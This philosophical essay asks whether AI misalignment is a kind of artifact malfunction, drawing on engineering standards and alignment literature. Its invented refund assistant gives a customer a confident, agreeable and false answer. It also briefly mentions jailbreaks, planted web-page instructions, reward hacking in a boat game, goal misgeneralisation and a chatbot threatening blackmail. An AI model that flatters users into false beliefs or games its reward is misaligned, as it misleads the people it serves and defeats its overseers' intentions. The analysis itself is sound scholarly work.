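# Artifact function and malfunction: is a misaligned AI system malfunctioning?

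## What it means to ask whether a misaligned system is malfunctioning

An artifact is an object people make for a purpose, and it malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. A kettle that will not boil water is malfunctioning. Anyone can check this by filling it and pressing the switch, and two people can agree that it is broken even if they disagree about nearly everything else. AI researchers call a system *misaligned* when, roughly, what it aims at or tends to do does not match what some person or group intends or values. The question is whether "this AI system is misaligned" can be the same kind of report as "this kettle is broken".

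Whether misalignment is a kind of malfunction affects what someone must show to call a system misaligned. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem of aligning AI into a technical part, how to get values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values those should be. Gabriel argues that studying the facts cannot settle the normative part, because what people do and believe may be mistaken, and their moral beliefs vary widely. If misalignment is a kind of malfunction, however, one need only show what the system is for and that it fails at it. An engineer or a court might establish both without first settling what is good. If misalignment is something else, calling a system misaligned may involve a moral judgement, and anyone who rejects that judgement can reject the claim.

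People in the field already talk as if misalignment and malfunction were closely related. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a public statement of how its models should behave helps people tell "a bug or a feature", and that the company treats it as "a serious bug" when training teaches a model to act against the statement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists the risk of AI systems escaping human control under malfunctions, alongside fabricated information and flawed code, and says that misalignment makes such an escape more likely.

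Others distinguish misalignment from malfunction. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that people debating ethical or "value-aligned" systems skip the prior question of whether a given system functions. If misalignment is malfunction, the questions of whether a system works and whether it is aligned have the same answer, and the tools for dealing with products that do not work would also apply to misaligned ones.

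### Artifacts and what they are for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact* breaks the standard definition into conditions. Someone must produce the object intentionally, which excludes the shavings on a woodcarver's floor. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick picked up and thrown for a dog. The maker must also have a purpose, which excludes the scraps from a sheet of paper torn up for no particular reason.

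In ordinary English, "artifact" suggests something an archaeologist might dig up, but the definition is broader, and the encyclopedia lists software as a candidate. Trained AI models fit the definition reasonably well, since a company intentionally produces one by adjusting a huge number of parameters and has a purpose for the result. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats AI systems as artifacts and sorts them into kinds by the technical capability their makers design them to have, such as predicting a person's credit risk.

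The definition of an artifact has blurry edges. A path worn unintentionally between a kitchen and a garden may be identical to one made on purpose, and it seems odd that only the second should be an artifact. Training a network somewhat resembles wearing the first path, since the designers start and steer a process whose detailed results they do not choose. But they do start it on purpose, and a chair is still an artifact even if nobody planned its creak. Calling a model an artifact also leaves open what else it might be. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out Anthropic's hopes for its model Claude, refers to Claude as "it" but leaves open whether Claude is more than an object.

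An artifact's *proper function* is what it is supposed to do. A plate's proper function is to hold food. People also set plates under plant pots or use them to press water out of sliced aubergine, but these are accidental functions. A plate is defective if it splits under a helping of potatoes, but not if it is merely too light to press aubergine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly reserves "malfunction" for failures of proper function. An artifact must therefore be able to keep its proper function after losing the ability to perform it. A kettle with a burnt-out element is still for boiling water, which is why its failure to boil water is a malfunction.

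Philosophers disagree about what gives an artifact its proper function. The main candidates are its designer's intentions, how people use it, and a history in which things of its type are reproduced because of some effect they have.

The function of a general-purpose AI system is harder to identify than that of a kettle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function. A model that can draft a contract, write software and summarise a medical paper has no obvious single function comparable to boiling water. Often its function becomes definite only when somebody deploys it for a particular purpose.

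A *descriptive* claim is about what is the case, such as "this kettle takes nine minutes to boil". An *evaluative* claim is a claim that something is good or bad, or ought to be otherwise, such as "nine minutes is too long". A descriptive claim can be about values. "The company intended its model to be honest" is descriptive, because someone who doesn't care about honesty could check it in the company's papers. "Malfunction" is harder to classify because its definition contains the words "supposed to", which can be used to report somebody's plan or to express a demand.

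### Making and deploying a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text using a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying numerical strength, called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. During *pre-training*, they run a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the network, which predicts what comes next. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which is not yet an assistant. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but what it writes may be false.

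*Post-training* turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and coding, the score can come from an automatic check. For much else, it comes from people who rate or compare answers, or from a second model trained to predict such ratings.

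Training adjusts the model's weights based only on the score. If raters score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one, training makes confident wrong answers more likely, whatever the developers intended. Gabriel describes a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game, and it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

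Some developers also write down what they want their systems to be. Askell and colleagues present their text as a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. These documents are unusually rich evidence of what an artifact is for, because few manufacturers write eighty pages about the character they hope their product will have.

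But they are evidence about the target, and both companies admit that their models miss it. OpenAI usually writes its specification for a point up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up with the latest version. Training also cannot cover every situation, and it sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong thing. A model may even give the right answers in training for reasons nobody intended, and then behave differently when the situation changes.

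The developer, or *designer*, then combines the finished model with other parts, such as a chat window and filters for harmful content. Another business, the *operator*, may build a product on top, typically by writing standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The *user* is the person who types into the chat window, usually without seeing those instructions. Askell and colleagues compare the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency, whose rules of conduct take precedence over the owner's. In one example, an airline instructs its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, even if a passenger asks. They want the model to comply, as a new employee would after guessing that the airline didn't want to appear to be predicting delays. But the passenger may have opened the chat to find out about delays.

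### The thesis

The claim that misalignment is malfunction can now take an exact form.

> For some source of function, an AI system is misaligned if and only if it fails to perform a proper function it has from that source, in conditions where it is supposed to.

A source of function is whatever gives an artifact its proper function, such as a designer's intention. The clause about conditions rules out cases like a kettle that stays cold during a power cut, which is not broken.

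The claim that a system is misaligned if and only if it fails to perform some proper function combines two claims, either of which can be false. The first is that every such failure is a case of misalignment. An assistant that cannot read a blurred photograph of a receipt fails at its job, but most people would attribute this to limited ability and would not call the system misaligned. The second is that every misaligned system fails to perform some proper function. A chatbot that a swindler builds to talk pensioners out of their savings, and that is very good at it, performs the function its designer gave it, yet what it does clearly doesn't match what the pensioners want.

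Either claim would be useful without the other. If every system that fails at its function is misaligned, but some misaligned systems have no such failure, then demonstrating a failure proves misalignment, while finding none proves little. If instead every misaligned system fails at its function, but some aligned systems do too, then showing that a system has no such failure proves it isn't misaligned, while finding one is only a reason to investigate further.

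The words "for some source" also require that the same source apply to every system. If a critic could appeal to the designer's intention in one case and the customer's use in the next, the thesis would be almost impossible to refute. Designers, operators and users want different things from the same chatbot, so at any moment it is probably failing to do what at least one of them wants.

"Misaligned" is just as hard to define. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that asking whether a system is aligned requires knowing for whom, to what degree and by what standard. The same reply can match an operator's intentions but conflict with a user's. Researchers and regulators use several definitions, and the thesis that a misaligned system is malfunctioning could be true under only some of them.

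If a misaligned system is malfunctioning, then misalignment is as factual as malfunction is. But someone who wants to report misalignment as a fact, the way one reports that a kettle is broken, must also show that "supposed to", in the definition of malfunction, describes a fact about the artifact rather than an opinion about how things ought to go.

### The refund assistant

Chatbots are known to misstate company policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents an AI system citing a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist. In the following invented case, the error is instead to the customer's disadvantage.

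A lab trains an assistant to be helpful to its users and honest with them, and publishes a specification saying so. It hires raters to compare the assistant's answers. The raters work fast, rarely check facts, and tend to prefer answers that agree with what the user has just said and sound confident. Nobody at the lab notices this pattern. A retailer of household goods then licenses the assistant, gives it the shop's returns policy, and instructs it to settle complaints cheaply. The instructions don't mention lying.

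A customer's kettle stops working six weeks after she bought it. The shop gives full refunds on faulty appliances for ninety days. She tells the shop's chat assistant that she has probably left it too late and asks what she is owed. The assistant warmly agrees, without hedging, that it is too late for a refund. She thanks it and closes the chat.

Nobody would hesitate to say that the broken kettle is malfunctioning, but the assistant is harder to classify. The lab had meant it to be honest, and it gave a false answer. The answer was also agreeable and confident, which the ratings had reinforced. It disposed of a complaint at no expense to the retailer, which had installed the assistant to dispose of complaints cheaply. The customer had wanted to learn what the shop owed her for the kettle, and she left wrongly believing that it owed her nothing.

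## Malfunction and other kinds of failure

Artifacts often fail to do their job without being broken, and so do AI systems. Anyone who wants to treat misalignment as malfunction therefore needs a way to tell malfunctions from other failures. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, offered a definition as a first attempt. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> A failure of an artifact is a malfunction if and only if (a) the artifact fails to perform its intended function, and that function is physically possible to perform; and (b) the failure happens while a competent operator is trying to use the artifact for that function, in conditions its makers designed it for.

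Baker uses "operator" to mean the person using the thing, such as a driver, and not the business that deploys a model. In the refund case, Baker's operator is the customer.

### Testing the definition

A car with an empty tank will not start, but it is not malfunctioning, because its makers never meant it to run without fuel. A computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old is not malfunctioning either, because the child is not a competent operator. Both machines would work if the car had fuel and the computer had a competent operator.

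Baker accepts that machines built to run forever had the function of producing perpetual motion, since their makers intended it. But she does not call their stopping a malfunction, because nothing could perform that function. She says the same of an amulet meant to protect its owner and harm the owner's enemies. The amulet operates exactly as its maker planned, but the plan could never have worked. A device that explodes because its designer misjudged the gas pressure inside it is different, since its mechanism does not operate as the designer expected.

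For an artifact to malfunction, its function must be possible, but that particular object need not be able to perform it. A key cut from metal that is too soft will never open the door, but it still malfunctions because keys can open doors. Baker lists four sources of malfunction: badly chosen material, as in this key; defective material, such as mortar with too much sand in it; damage, such as the hole in the space shuttle *Columbia*; and defective design.

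Baker's example of defective design is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank exploded on impact, but this example is hard to fit to her definition. If the designers had only ordinary driving in mind, a collision was not among the conditions they designed the tank for, and the explosion was not a malfunction. To reach Baker's verdict, the definition must also include conditions that the designers should have allowed for, such as rear-end collisions, which do happen. Calling the tank defective then involves a judgement about what the designers ought to have done.

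The Pinto is relevant to the refund assistant because nothing in the assistant broke. It agreed because training had made it agreeable. It can be malfunctioning only if malfunction includes defective design as well as breakage.

The requirement that the function be possible also affects AI. Suppose a company sells software to identify dishonest job applicants from their photographs, and faces carry no information about honesty. By Baker's definition, the software is like the amulet, so it doesn't malfunction when it rejects an honest applicant. That conclusion seems odd, and some philosophers disagree with Baker. *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) reports that Michael Roberts treats artifacts with impossible functions as severe cases of malfunction. Toyoshima and Jansen prefer to say that the amulet may have no function of warding off spirits, only a "placebo capacity"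 to satisfy someone who believes in it. The photograph software may likewise satisfy a hiring manager who wants reassurance that applicants have been checked.

On Baker's view, one also has to be careful not to state an assistant's function too ambitiously. If a lab says its assistant is for answering every question correctly, it has given the assistant a function that nothing could perform, so no wrong answer would be a malfunction. But an assistant can report a returns policy that it has in front of it, so misreporting the policy could be a malfunction.

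### Having a malfunction and malfunctioning

Baker defines malfunction as an event, but a car can be broken while it is parked. In earlier work that Toyoshima and Jansen take up, Ludger Jansen distinguished *having* a malfunction from *malfunctioning*. An object has a malfunction if it has the function of doing something in a certain situation but would not do it, because it currently lacks the *disposition* to. A disposition is a property that shows itself in the right circumstances, as a glass's fragility does when someone drops the glass. An object is malfunctioning if it is in the situation and does not perform that function. A car whose ignition plug is soaked with fuel has a malfunction even while it is parked, and it is malfunctioning when somebody turns the key and it fails to start.

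Having a malfunction is the better match for misalignment, because misalignment concerns what a system aims at or tends to do. If the refund assistant would agree with any customer who wrongly thinks she is too late for a refund, it has a malfunction before any customer uses it, and a tester could find it. The thesis that a misaligned system "fails to perform" a proper function should therefore cover systems that would fail if the situation arose.

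Jansen's distinction also gives a reason why a function cannot simply be a disposition. In a malfunction, the object has the function but lacks the disposition, which is impossible if they are the same thing. Basic Formal Ontology, a standard scheme for classifying things in information systems, treats functions as dispositions that an object has because of its physical make-up and how it came to be made that way. If a car's function of driving were its disposition to drive, the car would lose both when fuel soaks the spark plug. It would then not be failing at anything by standing still, because it would no longer have the function of driving.

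Toyoshima and Jansen argue that soaking the plug changes the car itself. They therefore reject a possible defence of the scheme, that the soaked car keeps its disposition to drive and the fuel merely blocks it. They contrast the soaked car with one chained to a heavy block of concrete. Nothing inside the chained car has changed, so it keeps its disposition to drive even though it can't move. It isn't malfunctioning, because no car has the function of driving while chained to concrete.

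In their account, a function still rests on some disposition, which may depend on things outside the object, as a key's power to open a particular lock depends on that lock. The "supposed to" in a function comes from somebody's intention to use the object. They apply the account only to material artifacts and leave software aside as a potentially complex case.

Even so, the argument rules out inferring an AI model's function from what it reliably does. If a model's function were whatever it is disposed to do, no model could ever malfunction. The refund assistant, which reliably agrees with people, would be doing its job even when agreeing misled a customer.

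### Whether a broken corkscrew is a corkscrew

An artifact may keep its function after losing the ability to perform it, but whether it still counts as an artifact of its kind depends on what "malfunctioning" means. *Two Conceptions of Technical Malfunction* (Jespersen and Carrara 2011) distinguishes two readings of the word. On the *subsective* reading, a malfunctioning corkscrew is still a corkscrew, just as a rusty one is. On the *privative* reading, it is not a corkscrew, just as a fake banknote is not a banknote. On both readings, it lacks the disposition to function as a corkscrew. Jespersen and Carrara (2013) later developed a logic to address this question in *A new logic of technical malfunction*.

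The answer may differ from one kind of thing to another. Toyoshima and Jansen give the example of a smartphone that can't make calls. Whether it is still a smartphone depends on whether smartphones are a kind of telephone. Baker holds that a hammer whose rubber head has worn away is still a hammer, even if it never drives another nail. But she also thinks that the space shuttle *Columbia* stopped existing when it broke up, and that there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that is not a hammer.

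The privative reading is awkward for anyone who wants to call misalignment a malfunction. If a misaligned assistant is no longer an assistant, it is unclear why the standard for assistants should apply to it. One could reply that it still falls short of what its makers meant it to be, but then the standard comes from their intention, and the word "assistant" adds little.

Both readings also require a noun for the kind of thing being judged. The refund assistant did well as a language model, since it produced a fluent reply that fitted the conversation, but it failed as a customer-service agent. People rarely have this trouble with a corkscrew, because "corkscrew" names its job, while "general-purpose model" names hardly any job. Baker's definition avoids the problem by referring directly to the particular artifact's intended function, but someone still has to say what that function is.

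Philosophers who want to keep technical artifacts apart from works of art have proposed four marks of technical malfunction:

- Calling an artifact malfunctioning implies a negative evaluation and a reason to avoid using it.
- The cause lies in the artifact itself and not in its circumstances.
- The artifact still belongs to its kind, as on the subsective reading.
- People sometimes repair such artifacts.

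The refund assistant has at least two of these marks. The cause of the false answer is in its weights, which the raters' preferences shaped. (If the retailer had uploaded last year's returns policy, the cause would have been in the circumstances.) The lab can also try to repair the assistant by training it further. It is less clear that there is a reason to avoid using it. The customer has one, but a retailer that wants to settle complaints cheaply may be happy to leave it running. Whether "malfunction" implies a negative evaluation is itself disputed.

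### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms engineers use for the steps between a hidden defect and a visible breakdown. A *failure* is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, meaning service that carries out the system's function. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can stay dormant until an input activates it, and many errors never become visible outside the system.

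In the refund case, the fault is the tendency to agree with customers, which training left in the weights. It lies dormant while customers ask neutral questions such as "how long do I have to return a kettle?" and becomes active when a customer writes that she has probably left it too late. The error is the internal state that leads towards agreement, and the failure is the false answer. Avižienis and colleagues would also call the failure unsignaled, because nothing warned the customer. A dormant fault is close to what Jansen calls having a malfunction.

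A single failure is different from a failure of *dependability*, which occurs when a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. The distinction is useful for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. Each wrong answer is a failure, but whether the model is undependable depends on how many wrong answers people will accept and how much harm those answers do.

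For Avižienis and colleagues, a system fails when it does not carry out its function, even if it does everything in its written specification. In that case the specification was faulty, though people may realise this only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the only specification for the refund assistant had been the retailer's instruction to settle complaints cheaply. The assistant's false answer would have met that specification. But if the answer appalled the retailer, the instruction had not accurately described what the retailer wanted the assistant to do. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify, whereas a kettle can be tested by filling it and pressing the switch.

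### Malfunction in the car industry

Carmakers use "malfunction" more narrowly than Baker does. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually known as ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction, for instance because a component degrades or a sensor's software crashes. The standard covers departures from the intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe.

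However, a system without such faults can still do something dangerous. ISO (2022) covers these hazards in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". In one example, a car brakes on a highway because its automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO attributes this to a *performance insufficiency*, such as inaccurate perception. The other cause it recognises is an insufficient specification, such as one that omits an uncommon road sign. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the standard's subject as hazards from "correct but inadequate function".

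By Baker's definition, braking for a road sign is a malfunction, because the driver is competent, the car is on the kind of road the system is designed for, and it is possible to tell signs from vehicles. The car industry would call it an insufficiency instead, because ISO assigns all shortcomings of AI algorithms to ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that fails to identify objects on the road even though no hardware has failed. If AI developers adopted this usage, a misaligned model whose code ran correctly would have an insufficiency, not a malfunction.

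This is weaker evidence against the thesis than it looks, because the standards mainly divide up which problems each one covers. ISO acknowledges that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but explains that they call for different measures. The division is also blurry in practice. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a sensor that has drifted out of calibration with age may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis.

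ISO/PAS 8800, more recent guidance for AI in cars, adapts both standards to machine learning. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that this shifts the focus from the implementation to the data and tools, and objects that the guidance assumes somebody has already turned acceptable risk into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. For the refund assistant, somebody would first have to decide how many customers it is allowed to mislead. This decision is partly moral, since ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable by "valid societal moral concepts".

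### Normal conditions for a general-purpose model

Baker's and Jansen's accounts both require someone to specify the conditions in which an artifact is supposed to work. Engineers of automated cars write these conditions down as the *operational design domain*, which can include places, times and weather. The domain is limited at most levels of driving automation but unlimited at level 5, full automation.

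A general-purpose model looks more like a level 5 self-driving car than like a kettle, because its makers often do not list the situations in which it should work. If its domain is unlimited, the clause about conditions excludes nothing, so every failure at an intended task is a malfunction, including a poor translation from a language known only from forty inscriptions. But if the makers designed it for no conditions in particular, it is hard to see how any failure could count as a malfunction.

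Deployment makes the question easier. Once the retailer installs the model to answer questions about returns, its normal conditions include customers who are annoyed, misspell things, or have the deadline wrong. The woman with the kettle was well within those conditions. The lab also couldn't call her an incompetent operator, since the shop offers the chat window to anyone who has bought something.

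A customer might ask the same assistant something outside its job, such as whether she can descale her kettle with bleach. By Baker's definition, a dangerous answer may not be a malfunction, because nobody designed the assistant to give advice about chemicals. Under ISO 21448, however, makers have to plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as a driver switching on a highway function in a town, where it misses a stop sign. A similar rule for chat assistants would hold the lab or the retailer responsible for the bleach answer, whether or not it counted as a malfunction.

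### Inputs crafted to make a model fail

Some people write messages designed to make a model misbehave. In a *jailbreak*, for instance, someone gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, perhaps by presenting the request as a scene in a play. This person is not trying to use the model for its intended function, so Baker's definition seems to exclude the result. ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats, which another standard covers, and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use.

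Avižienis and colleagues count intruders as part of the environment in which people use a system, along with the weather and the power supply. They say an attack usually succeeds only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault. They compare this to radiation getting into equipment that lacks shielding. On this view, a successful jailbreak usually exposes a fault the model already had.

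A lock helps to reconcile these views. A lock that a burglar can open with a hairpin is defective, even though the burglar isn't using it to secure the door, because locks are for keeping out people who want to get in. The householder is the one using the lock, and she has used it properly. Similarly, a lab that trains a model to refuse to explain how to make a poison expects that some people will push. When a clever message extracts the recipe, the model has failed in the conditions the refusal was for. If a prankster gets the refund assistant to write a rude poem about the shop, a malfunction is less obvious, unless the retailer wanted an assistant that could withstand pranksters.

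The attacker may also be someone other than the user. An assistant that reads web pages can encounter text that a stranger planted to redirect it. The user is competent and is using the assistant for its intended purpose, so by Baker's definition the only open question is whether its makers designed it for conditions that include hostile pages. If they built it to read the open web, hostile pages are hard to exclude from those conditions.

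But no lock withstands everything, and one that gives way after an hour of cutting with an angle grinder is not malfunctioning, just as the car chained to concrete is not. Similarly, a patient attacker may eventually find a message that works on a model. Whether a model that yields on the ten-thousandth attempt is defective depends on how much resistance it was supposed to offer. Lock manufacturers can have their products graded for resistance, but a lab that promises only that its model "refuses harmful requests" has not specified how much effort an attack must take before the model's failure no longer counts as a malfunction.

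## Misalignment as researchers and regulators define it

Every definition of misalignment compares some feature of an AI system with something people want or value, but researchers disagree about which feature and which standard to use. Some look at the objective that developers train a system towards, and others at the goals it ends up with or at what it does. The standard may be human values, human welfare, or only what the designers wanted.

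### What each definition compares

In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge defines a system as misaligned if the objectives people put into it are not aligned with human values. Boge derives this definition from one by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on AI. In machine learning, the objective is usually a *loss function*, a formula for how far the system is from what its developers asked for. Training adjusts the system to make that distance as small as possible.

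On this definition, a system can be misaligned solely because of what its developers asked for. The swindler's chatbot is misaligned because its objective conflicts with human values, even though it does exactly what the swindler built it to do. Boge adds that a system can conflict with human values even when its loss function is not the cause. For example, COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, picked up racial biases from the past court decisions in its training data.

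In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call an AI misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour using a reward function that differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans". A reward function scores each action in each situation, and the relevant humans can include the designer, the user and anyone else the system affects. The paper compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract. People routinely sign incomplete contracts because nobody can foresee every situation a contract should cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors in reward functions are just as routine and mostly unavoidable.

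If they are right, almost every system that developers train with a reward function is misaligned, including those that do their jobs well. It would be strange to say that all of these systems are malfunctioning. Kettle designers didn't foresee everything either, and most kettles work. Showing that a system is misaligned in this sense also requires knowing what people's true welfare is, whereas an engineer can test a kettle without knowing that.

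Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, proposes a narrower definition, under which a system is aligned if its goals match what its designers want. The swindler's chatbot is aligned by this definition. Dung treats making AI beneficial as a separate problem, since a system perfectly aligned with malicious designers could do great harm.

By Dung's modest standard, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. For example, one can often predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. Similarly, one could predict the refund assistant's answers better by supposing that it aims to agree with customers than that it aims to inform them. The lab wanted an honest assistant, so the assistant is misaligned with the lab.

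The AI researcher Paul Christiano's notion of *intent alignment* is similar, but the person need not be the designer. An AI is aligned with someone in this sense if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it misunderstands the person or fails.

LaCroix, by contrast, allows misalignment to arise even when a system's objective is perfectly specified, for instance because people cannot effectively check its outputs. But a kettle is not malfunctioning just because its owner can't see the heating element. If misalignment can consist partly in what people can find out about a system, it is not always a defect in the system.

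### Misalignment and mistakes

Many safety researchers want a word for systems that pursue the wrong objective, as distinct from systems that pursue the right one and fail. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour caused by a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it wrongly predicts that a share will rise is incompetent, but it is not misaligned if its objective was to make money. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to a heat-seeking missile chasing the wrong target or an employee stealing from the company, and contrasts it with a nuclear plant melting down or an employee giving a bad presentation.

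Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to decide whether to blame a system's objectives or something else. Even the trading program is less clear than it looks, because given its mistaken beliefs about which shares will rise, its owner would be better off if it were trying to *lose* money. To call it aligned, one has to consider its beliefs and objectives together and ask, roughly, what the owner had in mind.

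Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguish four kinds of risk because they call for different precautions:

- **Misuse:** a user gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
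- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than its usual sense, which suggests a guilty mind. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has an *intrinsic reason* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put it into words. Even a loan program that is biased against minority applicants counts as misaligned. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the surroundings. If an assistant has no information that a user is at a funeral and makes a joke about death, they classify the joke as a mistake.

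By this test, the refund assistant is misaligned. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may have rewarded agreement during training, as the lab's raters did. If the assistant had relied on an out-of-date returns policy that the retailer had uploaded, its false answer would have been a mistake rather than misalignment.

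This distinction between misalignment and mistakes helps those who think misalignment is malfunction. One proposed mark of a malfunction is that its cause lies in the artifact rather than its circumstances, and Shah and colleagues likewise look for the reasons for misalignment inside the system. They say examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for a given input, whereas finding mistakes requires looking at where and how people use it.

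But Shah and colleagues also count failures of ability as mistakes. In one well-known case, an AI system presented a joke as serious advice, suggesting adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. They call this a mistake because the system failed to recognise sarcasm. By Baker's definition, it is a malfunction, assuming the system's makers meant it to give usable cooking advice when asked.

### "Malfunction" in official texts

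Official texts often group misalignment with ordinary error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes malfunctions as cases where AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". These include both loss of control and problems of reliability, the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. A misaligned system is one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

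These definitions overlap. A system that tends to act against its developer's intentions is not functioning as its developer intends, so it is unreliable as well as misaligned. An early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and "ruin" them, and the Report classes the chatbot as misaligned in the sense that nobody intended those outputs. By that standard, a model that adds up a bill wrongly is also misaligned, since nobody intends that either.

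The heading "malfunctions" is weak evidence that the Report considers misalignment a kind of malfunction. The Report uses its categories to organise a discussion of risks, and says that a risk may fall under several of them. Its definition of misalignment also covers systems that engineers would not call unreliable, such as one that does just what its developer and users intend but conflicts with the intentions of society as a whole.

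The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, such as someone's death. The Act does not define "malfunctioning", but an official applying the definition rarely needs to know exactly what it means, because an "incident" also qualifies. Suppose a hospital's triage system sends home a patient who then dies. The system may have misread the patient's notes, or it may have learned to keep queues short at the expense of sick people. Carlsmith would call the system misaligned only in the second case, but the death can be a serious incident in either case under the Act, which takes no position on whether misalignment is malfunction.

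### Failing without being misaligned

Dung gives a simple case against equating misalignment with malfunction. Someone writes a rudimentary chess program and wants it to play well, but it loses even to mediocre opponents. The program is trying to win, as its designer wants, but isn't good at chess. If its function was to beat such opponents, it fails at that function without being misaligned.

A more complicated case comes from an invented incident report, which someone posted on an internet forum to ask whether all undesired behaviour by an AI system is misalignment. In the report, the makers of a navigation app release several changes at once, including using collision reports from social media and steering drivers away from expected congestion more aggressively. The changes do well in testing.

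Then, one icy day in January, seven collisions happen within half an hour on the road out of a ski resort. The best way round is a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. The app diverts no more than 400 vehicles an hour for each collision, but nobody has set a limit on the total, so it can send up to 2,800 an hour down the county road. That road has no phone reception, so the app doesn't detect the jam and keeps sending cars. The queue reaches fourteen miles, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

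By Baker's definition, the app malfunctioned if its makers designed it for winter roads. Its function was to get drivers past congestion, which was possible, and the drivers were using it properly. An engineer could identify the fault as the separate limit for each collision, which caused no trouble until several collisions happened close together. But on Dung's and Carlsmith's definitions, the app was not misaligned, because it was aiming at what its makers wanted, even though it counted the cars badly.

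Other definitions are less favorable to the app. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could call it misaligned because its rule for choosing routes did not match the welfare of the people in the snow. Shah and colleagues' test is hard to apply. The lack of phone reception is an extrinsic reason, which suggests a mistake, but the app could have calculated from its own records how many cars it was diverting in total. People who agree on exactly how the app malfunctioned may therefore disagree about whether it was misaligned.

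### Pursuing the wrong goal well

The thesis also implies that every misaligned system fails at its function. A missile that flawlessly chases the wrong target still fails to do what its makers built it for, and Baker's definition does not require a malfunctioning artifact to be clumsy. The implication can therefore hold even though, in Carlsmith's comparisons, misaligned behaviour looks more like succeeding at the wrong task than like breaking.

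The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent was malfunctioning, however skilfully it moved, if the researchers built it to collect coins wherever they were. If they built it only for levels with the coin in its usual place, it performed its function, although its goal had been wrong all along.

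Malfunction depends more than misalignment does on the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" only if no input that the laws of physics allow would make it behave in a misaligned way. Those inputs could come from a world in which a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hit the same bridge in the same millisecond, and nobody designs a chat assistant for such a world. A system can fall short of full alignment without malfunctioning, because its bad goals may show only in situations it was never supposed to handle.

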